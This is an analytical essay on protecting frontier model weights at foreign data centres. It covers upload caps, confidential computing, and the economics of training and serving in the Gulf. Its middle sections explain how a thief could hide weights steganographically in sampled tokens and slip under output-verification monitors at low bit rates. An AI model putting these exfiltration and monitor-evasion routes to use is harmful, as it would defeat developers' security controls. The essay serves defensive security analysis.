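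Suppose a site has 1,400 racks, each with a copy of the 2-terabyte model, and produces 100 billion tokens a day. At about 4 bytes of text per token:

100,000,000,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 400 gigabytes a day

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 400 gigabytes a day = 5 days

The weights are as large as all the output the site generates in five days. Without a cap on outbound data, a thief with a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could send them out in under three minutes.

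The developer can't set the cap at exactly 400 gigabytes, because demand varies and customers would have to wait on busy days. If it allows twice the normal volume, a thief can use the spare half and finish in five days without delaying any answers, although somebody should notice that traffic has doubled. A thief who adds only a tenth to the normal traffic needs 50 days and is much harder to spot.

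According to a comment under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, the data a developer sends out in normal commercial use is probably similar in scale to the weights of its best model, and upload limits only make sense if that is true. The site in this example fits that description, since it sends out 2.8 terabytes a week, but a single cap for the whole site leaves little room for error.

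### A cap on each rack

The 400 gigabytes come from 1,400 racks, so the average rack sends out very little:

400 gigabytes ÷ 1,400 racks ≈ 0.286 gigabytes a day

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 0.286 gigabytes a day ≈ 7,000 days, or about 19 years

Under a site-wide cap, a thief who controls one rack can use the spare allowance of all 1,400. If each rack has its own cap, the thief gets only that rack's share. The table shows how long the theft takes if every cap allows twice the normal volume and the thief uses all the spare room:

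| Racks the thief controls | One cap for the site | A cap on each rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 days | 19 years |
| 14 | 5 days | 500 days |
| 140 | 5 days | 50 days |
| 1,400 | 5 days | 5 days |

A stolen model is worth much less once free models have caught up with it, which may take six to eight months. To copy all the weights out within eight months, a thief would have to control about 29 of the racks. A thief who bribed a technician to open one rack would still have to send the weights out over the network, and the copy would be complete long after the model had lost much of its value.

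The last row shows the main weakness. A flaw in the software that every rack runs could give a thief control of all 1,400 racks at once, and the caps on individual racks would then add no protection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar attack, in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. A developer could reduce this danger by running different software on different groups of racks, but it would then have to maintain several systems.

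The cap also has to cover every connection out of the rack, including the fast links to neighbouring racks, so that racks can't pool their allowances. This makes it awkward to spread one very large model over several racks. The storage server that supplies the weights at startup needs a fast outgoing connection, so it should hold only the encrypted file. Stolen weights could also leave by routes other than the site's main internet connection. IAPS lists covert channels and the management network, which administrators use to control the machines remotely.

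Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard keeps the most valuable models in isolated areas called Weight Enclaves. They want hardware to enforce the cap around each enclave, so that an intruder who controls the servers can't switch it off. The cap would still work if nobody detected the theft. They don't set specific thresholds, which would depend on the size of the model and the attacker the developer expects.

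However, a cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. Someone who controls the building might also be able to attach a cable that bypasses the device enforcing the cap. Outbound limits therefore work best against a hacker in another country and worst against the host state.

### Images, video and smaller files

The arithmetic so far is for a site that sends only text. A one-megabyte image is as large as 250,000 tokens. If the site also produces a million video clips a day, at an assumed 10 megabytes each, the clips total 10 terabytes a day, five times the size of the weights. An average rack's share of that traffic could carry out the weights in about nine months.

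The developer can avoid most of this by generating images and video with a separate model on separate racks. The racks that hold the most valuable text model can then keep their low cap. This doesn't work if one model produces text, images and speech, because its racks need a cap high enough for all of them.

Both the site's text output and the weights can be compressed. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) argues that compression should favour the defender, because text is extremely compressible and weights are generally harder to compress. If the site compresses its text to a quarter of its size, its daily output falls to 100 gigabytes and the weights equal 20 days of output.

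Thieves can also compress the weights. Rounding each weight to 1 byte halves the file, and engineers keep looking for further savings for reasons unrelated to theft. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026), for example, is about fitting models into less memory without changing their answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that weights can be compressed further than estimates of this kind had assumed. The developer should therefore base its cap on the smallest file that would still give a thief a useful model. Halving the size of that file halves every figure in the table.

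Sending out less data would also regain the margin. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's "thinking", the long working notes that many models write before they answer, before the output leaves the protected area. If nine-tenths of the 100 billion tokens were such notes, only 40 gigabytes a day would have to leave, and the weights would be as large as 50 days of output. All the notes would then have to stay on the site, even those the developer wanted to study.

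*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes stricter limits for more capable models. The best model would answer only short questions from a less capable one, which would write the full reply to the customer. This leaves hardly any room to smuggle out weights, but the customer gets mostly the less capable model's writing. The paper acknowledges that strict limits can harm legitimate users. A developer might accept such limits for a few unusually dangerous models, but probably not for its main product.

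### Why a training site is harder to cap

A training site has no customers, but its checkpoints can make it send out far more data than a serving site. If the developer saved a checkpoint every half hour and sent the weights from each to storage elsewhere, the site would send out 96 terabytes a day, about 240 times as much as the serving site in the example. A cap on outgoing traffic high enough to allow this would also let a thief copy out the weights dozens of times a day.

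The developer can keep nearly all the checkpoints in the building, but then an accident or a missile could destroy both the cluster and its backups. The developer could also raise the cap only for scheduled transfers, but an intruder could wait for one, and engineers with a failing run would want exceptions at short notice.

A tight cap is possible if the developer uses couriers for large transfers, as Thiergart and colleagues require. A run that stays in one building might need one delivery of the finished model and perhaps a few backups. A run spread over several sites would need couriers constantly, because the sites normally exchange updates about as large as the weights again and again. The draft's only example of avoiding this, described there as speculative, is reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates by courier once a day.

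Outgoing traffic is much easier to cap at a foreign site that only produces rollouts, because that traffic is text. The cap protects the new weights as well as it would protect a released model's weights, but it does not protect the rollouts.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief who controls a server could hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers instead of sending an obviously suspicious file. When a model writes, it calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The thief could replace some of the random picks with deliberate ones, so that the choice between two equally suitable words carries a hidden bit. The answer still reads normally, and an accomplice registered as a customer collects the bits. Hiding data in this way is called steganography.

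The developer can look for it by repeating the work. The software's random picks come from a starting number called a seed, so a second machine with the same model, question and seed should choose the same words. Rinberg and colleagues propose the following check:

1. A server at the edge of the site records every question, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted machine runs a secret random sample of them again.
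3. Software compares the two versions token by token.
4. Security staff investigate if the differences are too large or too many.

The second machine can check all the tokens of a finished answer in one pass, which is typically 3–10 times as fast as generating them one at a time. The check also finds ordinary bugs, which gives the developer another reason to pay for it.

Even machines that haven't been tampered with can produce different outputs, though, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. When two words are almost tied, that can change which one the model picks. The check has to allow for these differences, and a careful thief can hide information in them. On a model of 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues limited the hidden information to less than 0.5% of the traffic. In their example, stealing a 1-terabyte model from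 a site that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

If a frontier model allowed the same reduction, a thief at the 400-gigabyte site could take at most 2 gigabytes a day:

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 2 gigabytes a day = 1,000 days

That would be a great improvement over five days, and it applies even if the thief controls every rack. But nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

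The practical problem is deciding when to raise an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one mismatched token in 41–87% of honest responses, depending on the model. It then tested the earlier paper's classification of tokens with the simplest alarm rule, which raises an alarm after a single "dangerous" token. When the attacker didn't know the seed, this rule missed every attack and raised an alarm on every honest stream of responses. The earlier paper hadn't specified how to combine evidence over time, so the result shows only that one way of using its method fails.

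Their own method keeps a running score that starts at 1, rises after a response with suspicious mismatches, falls after one without, and triggers an alarm at 200. If future traffic resembles the sample used to calibrate it, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. In tests on four models, it caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6–14 responses, and raised no false alarms.

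An attacker who knows the seed can tamper only where honest machines also disagree, and the results against this attacker were mixed. On one model, the method caught every attack that hid about 0.026 bits per token or more. On another, it caught none within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that higher rate, the whole site would leak:

100,000,000,000 tokens × 0.0304 bits ≈ 3 billion bits, or 0.38 gigabytes a day

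2,000 gigabytes ÷ 0.38 gigabytes a day ≈ 5,300 days, or more than 14 years

So even the attack that escaped would be far too slow to steal the weights. But it could steal a 256-bit encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or eight long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets. A key that can decrypt a stored copy of the weights shouldn't stay on a serving machine longer than it takes to load them.

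For a site in Abu Dhabi, the machine that repeats the work to check it should be in the developer's home country, because it needs its own readable copy of the weights and the check is useless if the same intruder controls both machines. Sending home a 1% sample of the answers would mean transferring only 4 gigabytes a day, plus the questions. Some customers would object, such as a government that doesn't let its data leave the country.

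MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a similar arrangement for outside inspectors. A device on the cable, called a network tap, records what goes in and out, and another cluster repeats the work. Two groups have built prototypes of the tap. A mathematical proof that the answer came from the right model could in principle replace the second run, but according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, producing the proof slows the model by several orders of magnitude.

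Repeating the work only protects against weights leaking through the model's answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the records are accurate and that the thief has no other way to get the weights out. They also exclude attackers with unrestricted physical access to the machines, which the host state may have.

### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing deals with people who can already reach the machines, such as the landlord's administrators. It keeps the readable weights in a protected area, often called an enclave or trusted execution environment. Before sending the weights' key abroad, the developer needs proof that the enclave is real. That proof is called attestation. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a system that proves itself to a user before receiving private messages, and a developer could use the same method to release a model:

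1. The developer encrypts the weights at home and sends the file to the foreign site.
2. The foreign machine starts the serving software in its protected mode. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of that software.
3. The hardware signs a report containing the fingerprint, with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
4. A computer at home checks that the signature belongs to a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the software the developer approved.
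5. If both are correct, it sends the decryption key in a form that only that enclave can open.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights and starts serving customers.

If an administrator in Abu Dhabi has added a line of code that copies the weights, the software's fingerprint changes and the key never arrives. Attestation is therefore very useful against a dishonest operator who works through software. The developer still has to make sure the approved software has no flaws, because approved software passes the fingerprint check even if it is flawed.

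Once the service is running, the weights have different protection in different parts of the machine. *CloakLM* and Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* together give this picture:

| Where the weights are | What protects them |
|---|---|
| On disk, before loading | Encryption, with the key at home |
| In the main processor's memory | Encryption by the processor |
| On the link between the processor and the AI chip | Encryption |
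| On the fast links between AI chips in one protected group | Encryption |
| In the AI chip's own memory | Access controls only, so the weights are readable there |
| On the ordinary network between racks | Nothing, unless the developer adds its own encryption |

The AI chip's memory is left unencrypted because, according to *CloakLM*, encrypting it would slow each access too much. The hardware instead blocks requests from programs without permission. This stops a curious administrator, but anyone who bypasses this check can read the memory's contents.

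Nvidia's largest protected group is one Vera Rubin rack of 72 chips, which is enough for the trillion-weight example. A model that needs several racks has to send data between them over the ordinary network, and the protection is no longer end to end if even one machine lacks it.

*CloakLM* cites studies that put the slowdown from confidential computing at roughly 10–20%. A developer that competes on speed would notice, but the slowdown seems a modest sacrifice for keeping a foreign data center owner's staff out of a frontier model. It also seems a much smaller disadvantage than offering customers a model that is six months old.

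*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that the same enclave can protect users' questions and the developer's weights, so a thief would have to break the customers' privacy protection to steal the model. Customers may even pay for such an enclave. But it makes checking answers by rerunning the questions harder, because the developer would have to record questions it has promised not to see. The developer could rerun them inside a second enclave at home. A limit on outbound data doesn't conflict with the privacy promise, because it only requires measuring how much data leaves.

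### When someone else controls the building

Chipmakers design these protections against a particular set of attackers, called a threat model. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. The protections are meant to stop someone who controls the software around the chip, and someone else is expected to prevent attackers from getting physical access to it.

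At home, the developer can guard the machines itself or choose a landlord who has no reason to attack them. In Abu Dhabi, the guards may work for Khazna or answer to the Emirati state, which would have plenty of time to attack the hardware. It might hold a rack at customs, replace a component during a repair, or move a running machine to a laboratory while the cameras are off. The chip could still be genuine and run the approved software, so its attestation report would show nothing wrong. The report doesn't show who has physical access to the machine or what they have attached to it.

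The draft standard lists other gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend partly on the main processor's enclave, so a thief who breaks into the processor may also get past the AI chip's protection. Current chips also can't stop a sequence of individually permitted operations from adding up to a leak. Thiergart and colleagues want future chips to control access to their own memory and to detect tampering, perhaps erasing their secrets in response.

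Such features take years to develop, and developers need to request them while the chips are still being designed. The racks going into the Gulf in 2026 will therefore have only the protections Nvidia had already built in. A developer can add sealed cabinets, cameras that send footage to its home country, and staff from that country. These measures make an attack slower and easier to detect, but a determined government can still defeat them.

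### Scattering the weights in memory

*CloakLM* tries to make the readable weights less useful to a thief who copies them from outside the serving software. That software normally stores a model in long, orderly blocks, so a raw copy of the memory is fairly easy to interpret. *CloakLM* instead loads the layers in random order, scatters pieces of them around the chip's memory, and fills the link between the processor and the chip with meaningless traffic. The serving software has a map of where the pieces are, which a thief copying the memory from outside does not get.

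The tests used models of 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters on Nvidia L40S chips:

| Test | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a model from a copy of the chip's memory, in about eight hours | Up to 11 gigabytes | Not even 64 megabytes |
| Accuracy of a small model rebuilt from traffic on the processor–chip link | About 90% | About 50%, no better than guessing |
| Time to copy 48 gigabytes over that link while a model loads | 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |

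The defence added little delay. Scattering the pieces took about 1.5 seconds per chip, and doing it once every 1,000 steps did not measurably delay the answers. The extra traffic lengthened loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. Because the defence is about 300 lines of software rather than a new chip feature, a developer could try it on the machines it already has.

However, the results are weak evidence of what a state could do with more time. Eight hours is a reasonable limit for an intruder who might be discovered, but an intelligence service could work on a copy of the memory for months. The researchers simulated the attack on the link in software instead of attaching a physical device, and the model they rebuilt in that test was a tiny yes-or-no classifier.

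They acknowledge that an attacker who takes over the server's operating system or firmware, or changes the serving software itself, can still read the map and put the pieces back together. They also accept that someone with unrestricted physical control of a device can always recover data at some level. They aim to make the theft cost as much as training an equivalent model. That would be a real obstacle for a host state without the chips or skills to train one, but the tests are too small to show that the defence raises the cost that far.

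### What developers have put into use

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* is the clearest statement by a frontier developer on limiting outbound traffic. It describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" among more than 100 security measures for Claude Opus 4. The company announced them on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). Unusual outgoing traffic triggers the controls, and the security systems can then block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken deeply into its systems would find it very hard to take the weights before being detected. It gave no figures and didn't say whether the limits apply per machine or per site.

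Confidential computing for frontier weights is further behind. In June 2025, Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a paper on design principles and risks. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents the work as research on protecting both its weights and its users' data, and does not claim that Claude already runs this way. Pattern Labs notes that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 when it is available.

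The Canadian developer Cohere sells a service of this kind, Model Vault Encrypted. It runs models inside a protected virtual machine and uses an independent service from Intel to check the attestation. Cohere's *Security Model* promises that neither the infrastructure provider nor Cohere can read a customer's questions or the model's answers while the model is running. That promise is about customers' data, but the product shows that a developer can run a commercial service that relies on attestation.

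None of these statements covers a state that owns or guards the building. Anthropic's 2025 measures also require two people to approve any access to the weights, but its report describes the measures as protection against non-state attackers. A critical post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that the company's policy also committed it to withstand corporate spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The version of the policy quoted there excludes insiders who work for a state. Claude was running on Microsoft's chips in the UAE in 2025, and that version would not cover a technician there who secretly worked for Emirati intelligence.

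## How much foreign power each arrangement can use

Developers build abroad to get electricity, so even an arrangement that protects the weights perfectly is of little use to them if it leaves the foreign power idle. Training is the easiest work to move abroad, but it is also the work that Egan and others want to keep at home. No customer is waiting for an answer from a training run, so a developer can put it wherever power is cheap and quick to get. Serving is harder to move, because some customers need very fast answers and others can't let their data leave the country.

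A developer that trains at home and serves abroad therefore has to fill its foreign sites with serving, which is harder to move than training. Whether it can depends on how much of its computing goes to serving and how much of that serving can happen far from the customer.

### How computing divides between training and serving

The three views that Brookings compares on this question measure different things:

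- The International Energy Agency (IEA), which in 2026 put the shift to inference in the past, was describing the energy that AI already uses. It attributed the growth to reasoning models and AI agents, which need more computing for each task.
- McKinsey's date of 2027 came from a December 2025 model of future energy demand, in which inference keeps gaining share afterwards.
- The Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI, which found the trend unclear in August 2025, argued that more demand from customers could persuade developers to train larger models, which would offset the shift.

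The IEA and McKinsey can't both be right about the timing if they are counting the same thing. Brookings gives no percentages for any of the three and warns that reliable figures over time are hard to find.

None of these views shows how a frontier developer divides its own computing. Thousands of companies run AI models and never train one, so inference could dominate the world's AI energy use even if a company like OpenAI used most of its computing to develop new models. "Inference" can also include research work such as rollouts and internal tests. If 60% of a developer's energy goes to inference and a third of that is research, only 40% goes to serving customers. A reasonable guess for the share that goes to serving is 30–70%.

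The IEA expects data centers of all kinds to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. It expects consumption at AI-focused sites to triple. If serving merely kept its present share of that consumption, its electricity use would triple too.

### What serving alone could move abroad

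Some requests are more urgent than others. A live translator has to answer in a fraction of a second, but a company that wants 10,000 contracts summarised by morning can wait two hours for the work to start. An agent that spends the afternoon checking a program for errors can also run on another continent. If its files and tools are there too, only the instructions and the final result have to cross the ocean.

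IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text. Many of these tasks already take minutes, so an extra 0.2 seconds of signal travel time makes little difference. These tasks, the fastest-growing part of serving, may therefore also be the easiest to move abroad.

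Suppose a developer uses 1,000 megawatts on average and half of it goes to serving. Suppose also that 40% of the serving can wait, and that a third of the urgent requests come from customers near the foreign site:

Work that can wait: 500 × 0.4 = 200 megawatts

Urgent work for nearby customers: 300 × 1/3 = 100 megawatts

The developer could then move 300 megawatts, or 30% of its total, without sending any training abroad. The table repeats the calculation for other serving shares. For the arrangement that sends models abroad only after six months, the table assumes newer models account for 60% of use. All these inputs are illustrative.

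| Work allowed abroad | Serving is 30% of the total | Serving is 50% | Serving is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of encrypted weights | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Serving models at least six months old | 72 megawatts | 120 megawatts | 168 megawatts |
| Serving any released model | 180 megawatts | 300 megawatts | 420 megawatts |
| Training and research as well | 880 megawatts | 800 megawatts | 720 megawatts |

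The estimates for serving are probably too low, because they assume that urgent requests must stay near the customer. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that network delay doesn't matter much in most AI use today, though they expect it to matter more for self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation. Until those uses are common, data centres in Abu Dhabi could also answer many urgent requests from Virginia. For customers within the 2,000 miles that OpenAI mentions for Stargate UAE, the round trip through fibre takes light only about 0.03 seconds.

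The law may restrict serving more than distance does. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a site in the Gulf doesn't satisfy another country's privacy or data sovereignty rules. A German hospital that must keep its records in Germany can't use a data center in Abu Dhabi, however fast the connection. If customers with a quarter of the work that can wait refused to send it to the Gulf, the 300 megawatts in the example would fall to 250.

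A serving site also has quiet hours. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that chips are in nearly constant use during training, but that use falls below 70% once they switch to inference. Work that can wait could fill the quiet hours, as could requests from American customers, since midnight in Abu Dhabi is mid-afternoon in Virginia.

But flexible work can also help a developer get more power at home. Grid operators plan for the few hours a year when demand is highest. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the IEA estimates that the United States and the European Union could accommodate about 110 gigawatts of new data centers if data centers could reduce their demand just 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. That is 22 times the capacity of the planned Abu Dhabi campus. A developer could get through many of those hours by pausing work that isn't urgent. In March 2026, Google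 announced that it was putting a gigawatt of this flexibility into its contracts with American utilities. A developer should probably try this before it sends the same work to the Gulf.

### Whether serving could fill the Gulf's data centers

For the industry as a whole, the Gulf may have too little capacity for the limits on serving to matter much. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*, which the research firm published before the war, forecast a little over 6 gigawatts of operating data centers in the region by 2030. Epoch AI expects AI data centers worldwide to use more than 100 gigawatts by then. If half of that is serving:

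6 gigawatts ÷ 50 gigawatts = 12%

About an eighth of the world's serving would fill every Gulf data center in SemiAnalysis' forecast. Even if serving were only 30% of AI's power use, a fifth of the world's serving would fill them. The industry can therefore use the Gulf's power without training models there. But a developer with an unusually large share of its computing in the Gulf could still run out of suitable serving work.

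The region's electricity supply sets another limit. The six Gulf monarchies generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, less than a fifth of the American total. Six gigawatts running all year would take about 53 terawatt-hours, or 6.6% of the Gulf total. This looks feasible, but ten times as much would not be without an enormous number of new power plants.

Moving serving abroad also lets foreign electricity support training at home, because it frees domestic power. For example, a developer that moves 300 megawatts of serving from the United States to Abu Dhabi can use the 300 megawatts this frees to train in the United States.

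The swap works less well when the freed power is spread across many small sites. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter post on the agency's report, notes that data centers still cluster around cities and fibre networks, and suggests that the future may be modest-sized sites near cities instead of giant remote campuses. A developer that emptied ten such sites would have plenty of power in total but no single building large enough for a frontier training run.

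### Cheap power saves less than it seems

A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses:

1,000,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours = 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours

If electricity abroad costs 3 cents less per kilowatt-hour than at home, the developer saves about $263 million a year. That would pay for many security guards, but it is small compared with the cost of the chips.

There are two readings of what Stargate UAE will cost. Cabral, in *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, quotes the minister as giving that price for the whole five-gigawatt campus, while Reuters gives $30 billion for the first gigawatt. The Reuters version is more plausible if the price includes chips, since the other would leave only $6 billion per gigawatt. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that computer equipment makes up about 80% of the upfront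 cost of an AI data center. They assume that the equipment lasts four years and the buildings 15, and that American power costs 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. On those figures, a gigawatt costs:

| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Chips and other computer equipment ($24 billion over 4 years) | $6 billion |
| Electricity at 7.5 cents | $657 million |
| Buildings, electrical systems and cooling ($6 billion over 15 years) | $400 million |

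The saving of $263 million is less than 4% of the total. The chips in this table cost about nine times as much as the electricity. New Street Research, an investment firm, assumes more expensive power and puts the ratio at about seven.

Gulf power may not be cheaper than American power. Oxford Economics' *Why Gulf cities are strongly positioned to scale* gives industrial prices of 5 to 7 cents per kilowatt-hour in Riyadh and Abu Dhabi. The Next Web gives about 11 cents for Gulf markets before the war, and warns that large users can no longer count on cheap power even in energy-rich states. Compared with paying 7.5 cents in the United States, drawing a gigawatt in the Gulf would save $219 million a year at the lowest of these prices and cost $307 million more at the highest. The example's 3-cent saving is larger than the 2.5 cents these sources support at most.

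*Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, by the research organisation GovAI, compared the estimated cost of building and running a 100-megawatt site in the UAE and the United States. The totals were similar, with cheaper construction in the UAE and cheaper energy in the United States. GovAI calls its estimates provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a data center of that size in the UAE.

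The price of power matters more to a data center's landlord than to its tenants. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* excludes the cost of chips, because tenants bring their own, and finds that electricity prices and cooling needs explain the differences in cost between countries. A landlord such as Khazna might therefore care a great deal about a 3-cent difference in the price of power that OpenAI would hardly notice.

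### The value of getting power sooner

Chips earn nothing until they have electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. Their financial model adds up 12 years of income and costs, plus the value of the business at the end, and counts later money for less. By this measure, an American site is worth about $10 billion:

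| Change at a 100-megawatt American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |

A 3-cent change is 40% of the American price, so by the same scaling it is worth about $176 million over the life of the site, almost exactly the cost of a three-month delay. A developer would therefore gain about as much from getting power three months earlier as from paying 3 cents less for it.

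Before the war, a site in the UAE took about 22 months to go from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States. Together with differences in other costs, this made a UAE site worth about 3.5% more than a US one, or roughly $350 million.

Two of the model's authors also co-wrote the Just Security article of July 2026, which uses it to argue that the war has probably put the UAE behind. The model has two war scenarios:

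| Assumption or result | Short war | Prolonged war |
|---|---|---|
| Extra construction time | 6 months | 12 months |
| Rise in construction and other non-computer costs | 10% | 20% |
| War insurance, per year | 0.5% of the upfront cost | 1% of the upfront cost |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

In the prolonged case, a project in the UAE takes 34 months, as long as one in the United Kingdom. The short case may be too optimistic, since the ceasefire collapsed in July, a month after the model came out. Even so, a subsidy or a good customer could close a gap of 1.7%. In the same model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, roughly enough to close even the 7.8% gap after a prolonged war.

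Others are more confident about the Gulf. Alexander's *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026) argues that the region is still well placed, though he first completed the paper in late February, before Iran hit Amazon's data centers. The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war* reports that Emirati state-backed firms have kept building. This shows that they haven't given up, but not how much later or more expensive the sites will be.

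The two-month lead was also uncertain from the start. The UAE figure depends largely on Epoch AI's analysis of one project, Stargate UAE. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues had data on 20 projects, and they deliberately used slower figures than the averages they found. They also left out early planning and permitting, where an Emirati ruler's ability to override objections might save the most time.

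An American developer in a hurry can also generate power on site with gas turbines until the grid connection arrives. In the model, an American project of this kind takes 18 months, and one that waits for the grid takes 30. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, started its first 147 megawatts in 13 months. But turbines pollute, and their power usually costs more than the grid's. One of the largest manufacturers has sold out through 2028, and it would be hard to supply a site of several gigawatts with turbines alone.

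The model is a better guide to serving than to frontier training. The paper describes 100 megawatts as large but no longer enough for a frontier training run, although it expects the finances of a one-gigawatt site to be similar. The Gulf may have a larger advantage at five gigawatts, because few American grids could supply that much power to one site.

### Training one model on several sites

A developer with 500 megawatts in Texas and 500 in Abu Dhabi might want to use both for one training run. It could then use foreign power for training even if neither site was large enough alone. How it divided the work would determine what it exposed in Abu Dhabi.

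The simpler way is to give each site a full copy of the model and different training data. After every step, the sites exchange their changes, so that both copies stay the same. For the trillion-weight model at 2 bytes per weight, each site has to send about 2 terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds:

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 seconds = 200 gigabytes per second

That needs a connection of 1,600 gigabits per second in each direction, 16 times the 100-gigabit link in earlier examples. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way in 2023 across several of its data centers, using its own very fast network. A private link of that speed between Texas and Abu Dhabi would be much harder to get.

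The sites can also exchange changes less often. If each trains alone for 500 steps before they combine their results, the average traffic falls to 3.2 gigabits per second, which an ordinary commercial connection can carry. Google DeepMind tested such a method, called DiLoCo, in 2023. Eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and produced an equally good model, but no model in the tests had more than 400 million weights. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a related method to train a model of 10 billion weights on machines on three continents. That model is a hundredth the size of the trillion-weight example, so these results are encouraging for the developer but do not show that the method works for a frontier model.

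However often the two sites exchange data, Abu Dhabi holds a complete, current copy of the model throughout the run, so a thief there doesn't need the copy in Texas. A limit on outbound data would do little to prevent theft, because it would have to allow about 35 terabytes a day even if the sites exchanged data only every 500 steps. Splitting a run makes foreign power more useful for training, but it exposes the weights as much as training the whole model abroad would.

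The other way is to cut the model itself into parts. Texas might hold the first half of the layers and Abu Dhabi the second half, so neither site has the whole model. For each token of training text, Texas sends its intermediate results to Abu Dhabi, and Abu Dhabi sends back the corrections that Texas needs to adjust its half. Suppose this takes 10,000 numbers per token in each direction, at 2 bytes each, and the run covers 20 trillion tokens in 90 days:

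20,000,000,000,000 tokens × 20,000 bytes = 400,000 terabytes

This is more than 100 times the traffic that two full copies would exchange if they combined results every 500 steps. It requires about 411 gigabits per second in each direction for three months. The delay is easier to handle, because software can send many batches one after another and keep both sites busy while the signals travel. But each further split between distant sites adds waiting, and if the link fails, both sites must stop.

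Splitting the model between sites would protect the weights better than giving each site a full copy, because half the layers can't answer a question on their own. But a skilled thief might train a replacement for the missing half with far less computing than a new model needs, and the traffic from Abu Dhabi would help somewhat. That traffic would also hide the theft of the half held there, because at 51 gigabytes per second the site normally sends out as much data as its 1-terabyte half contains every 20 seconds. The developer would also have to make sure that no checkpoint or finished model in Abu Dhabi ever contained both halves.

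Thiergart and colleagues doubt that training across several sites can fit their draft standard. Their cap on outgoing data assumes that the model is much larger than anything the developer needs to send out. Neither way of splitting a run meets that assumption, and they ask for other controls where it fails. They also leave open whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection between enclaves against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row, and invite evidence that could change the rule.

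Until then, the sites would have to rely on the draft's couriers. A day contains 8,640 ten-second steps, so if the sites exchanged results once a day, their copies of the model would drift apart for about 17 times as long as in the 500-step example. A flight from Texas to Abu Dhabi takes about 15 hours, and every set of drives would also have to clear Emirati customs.
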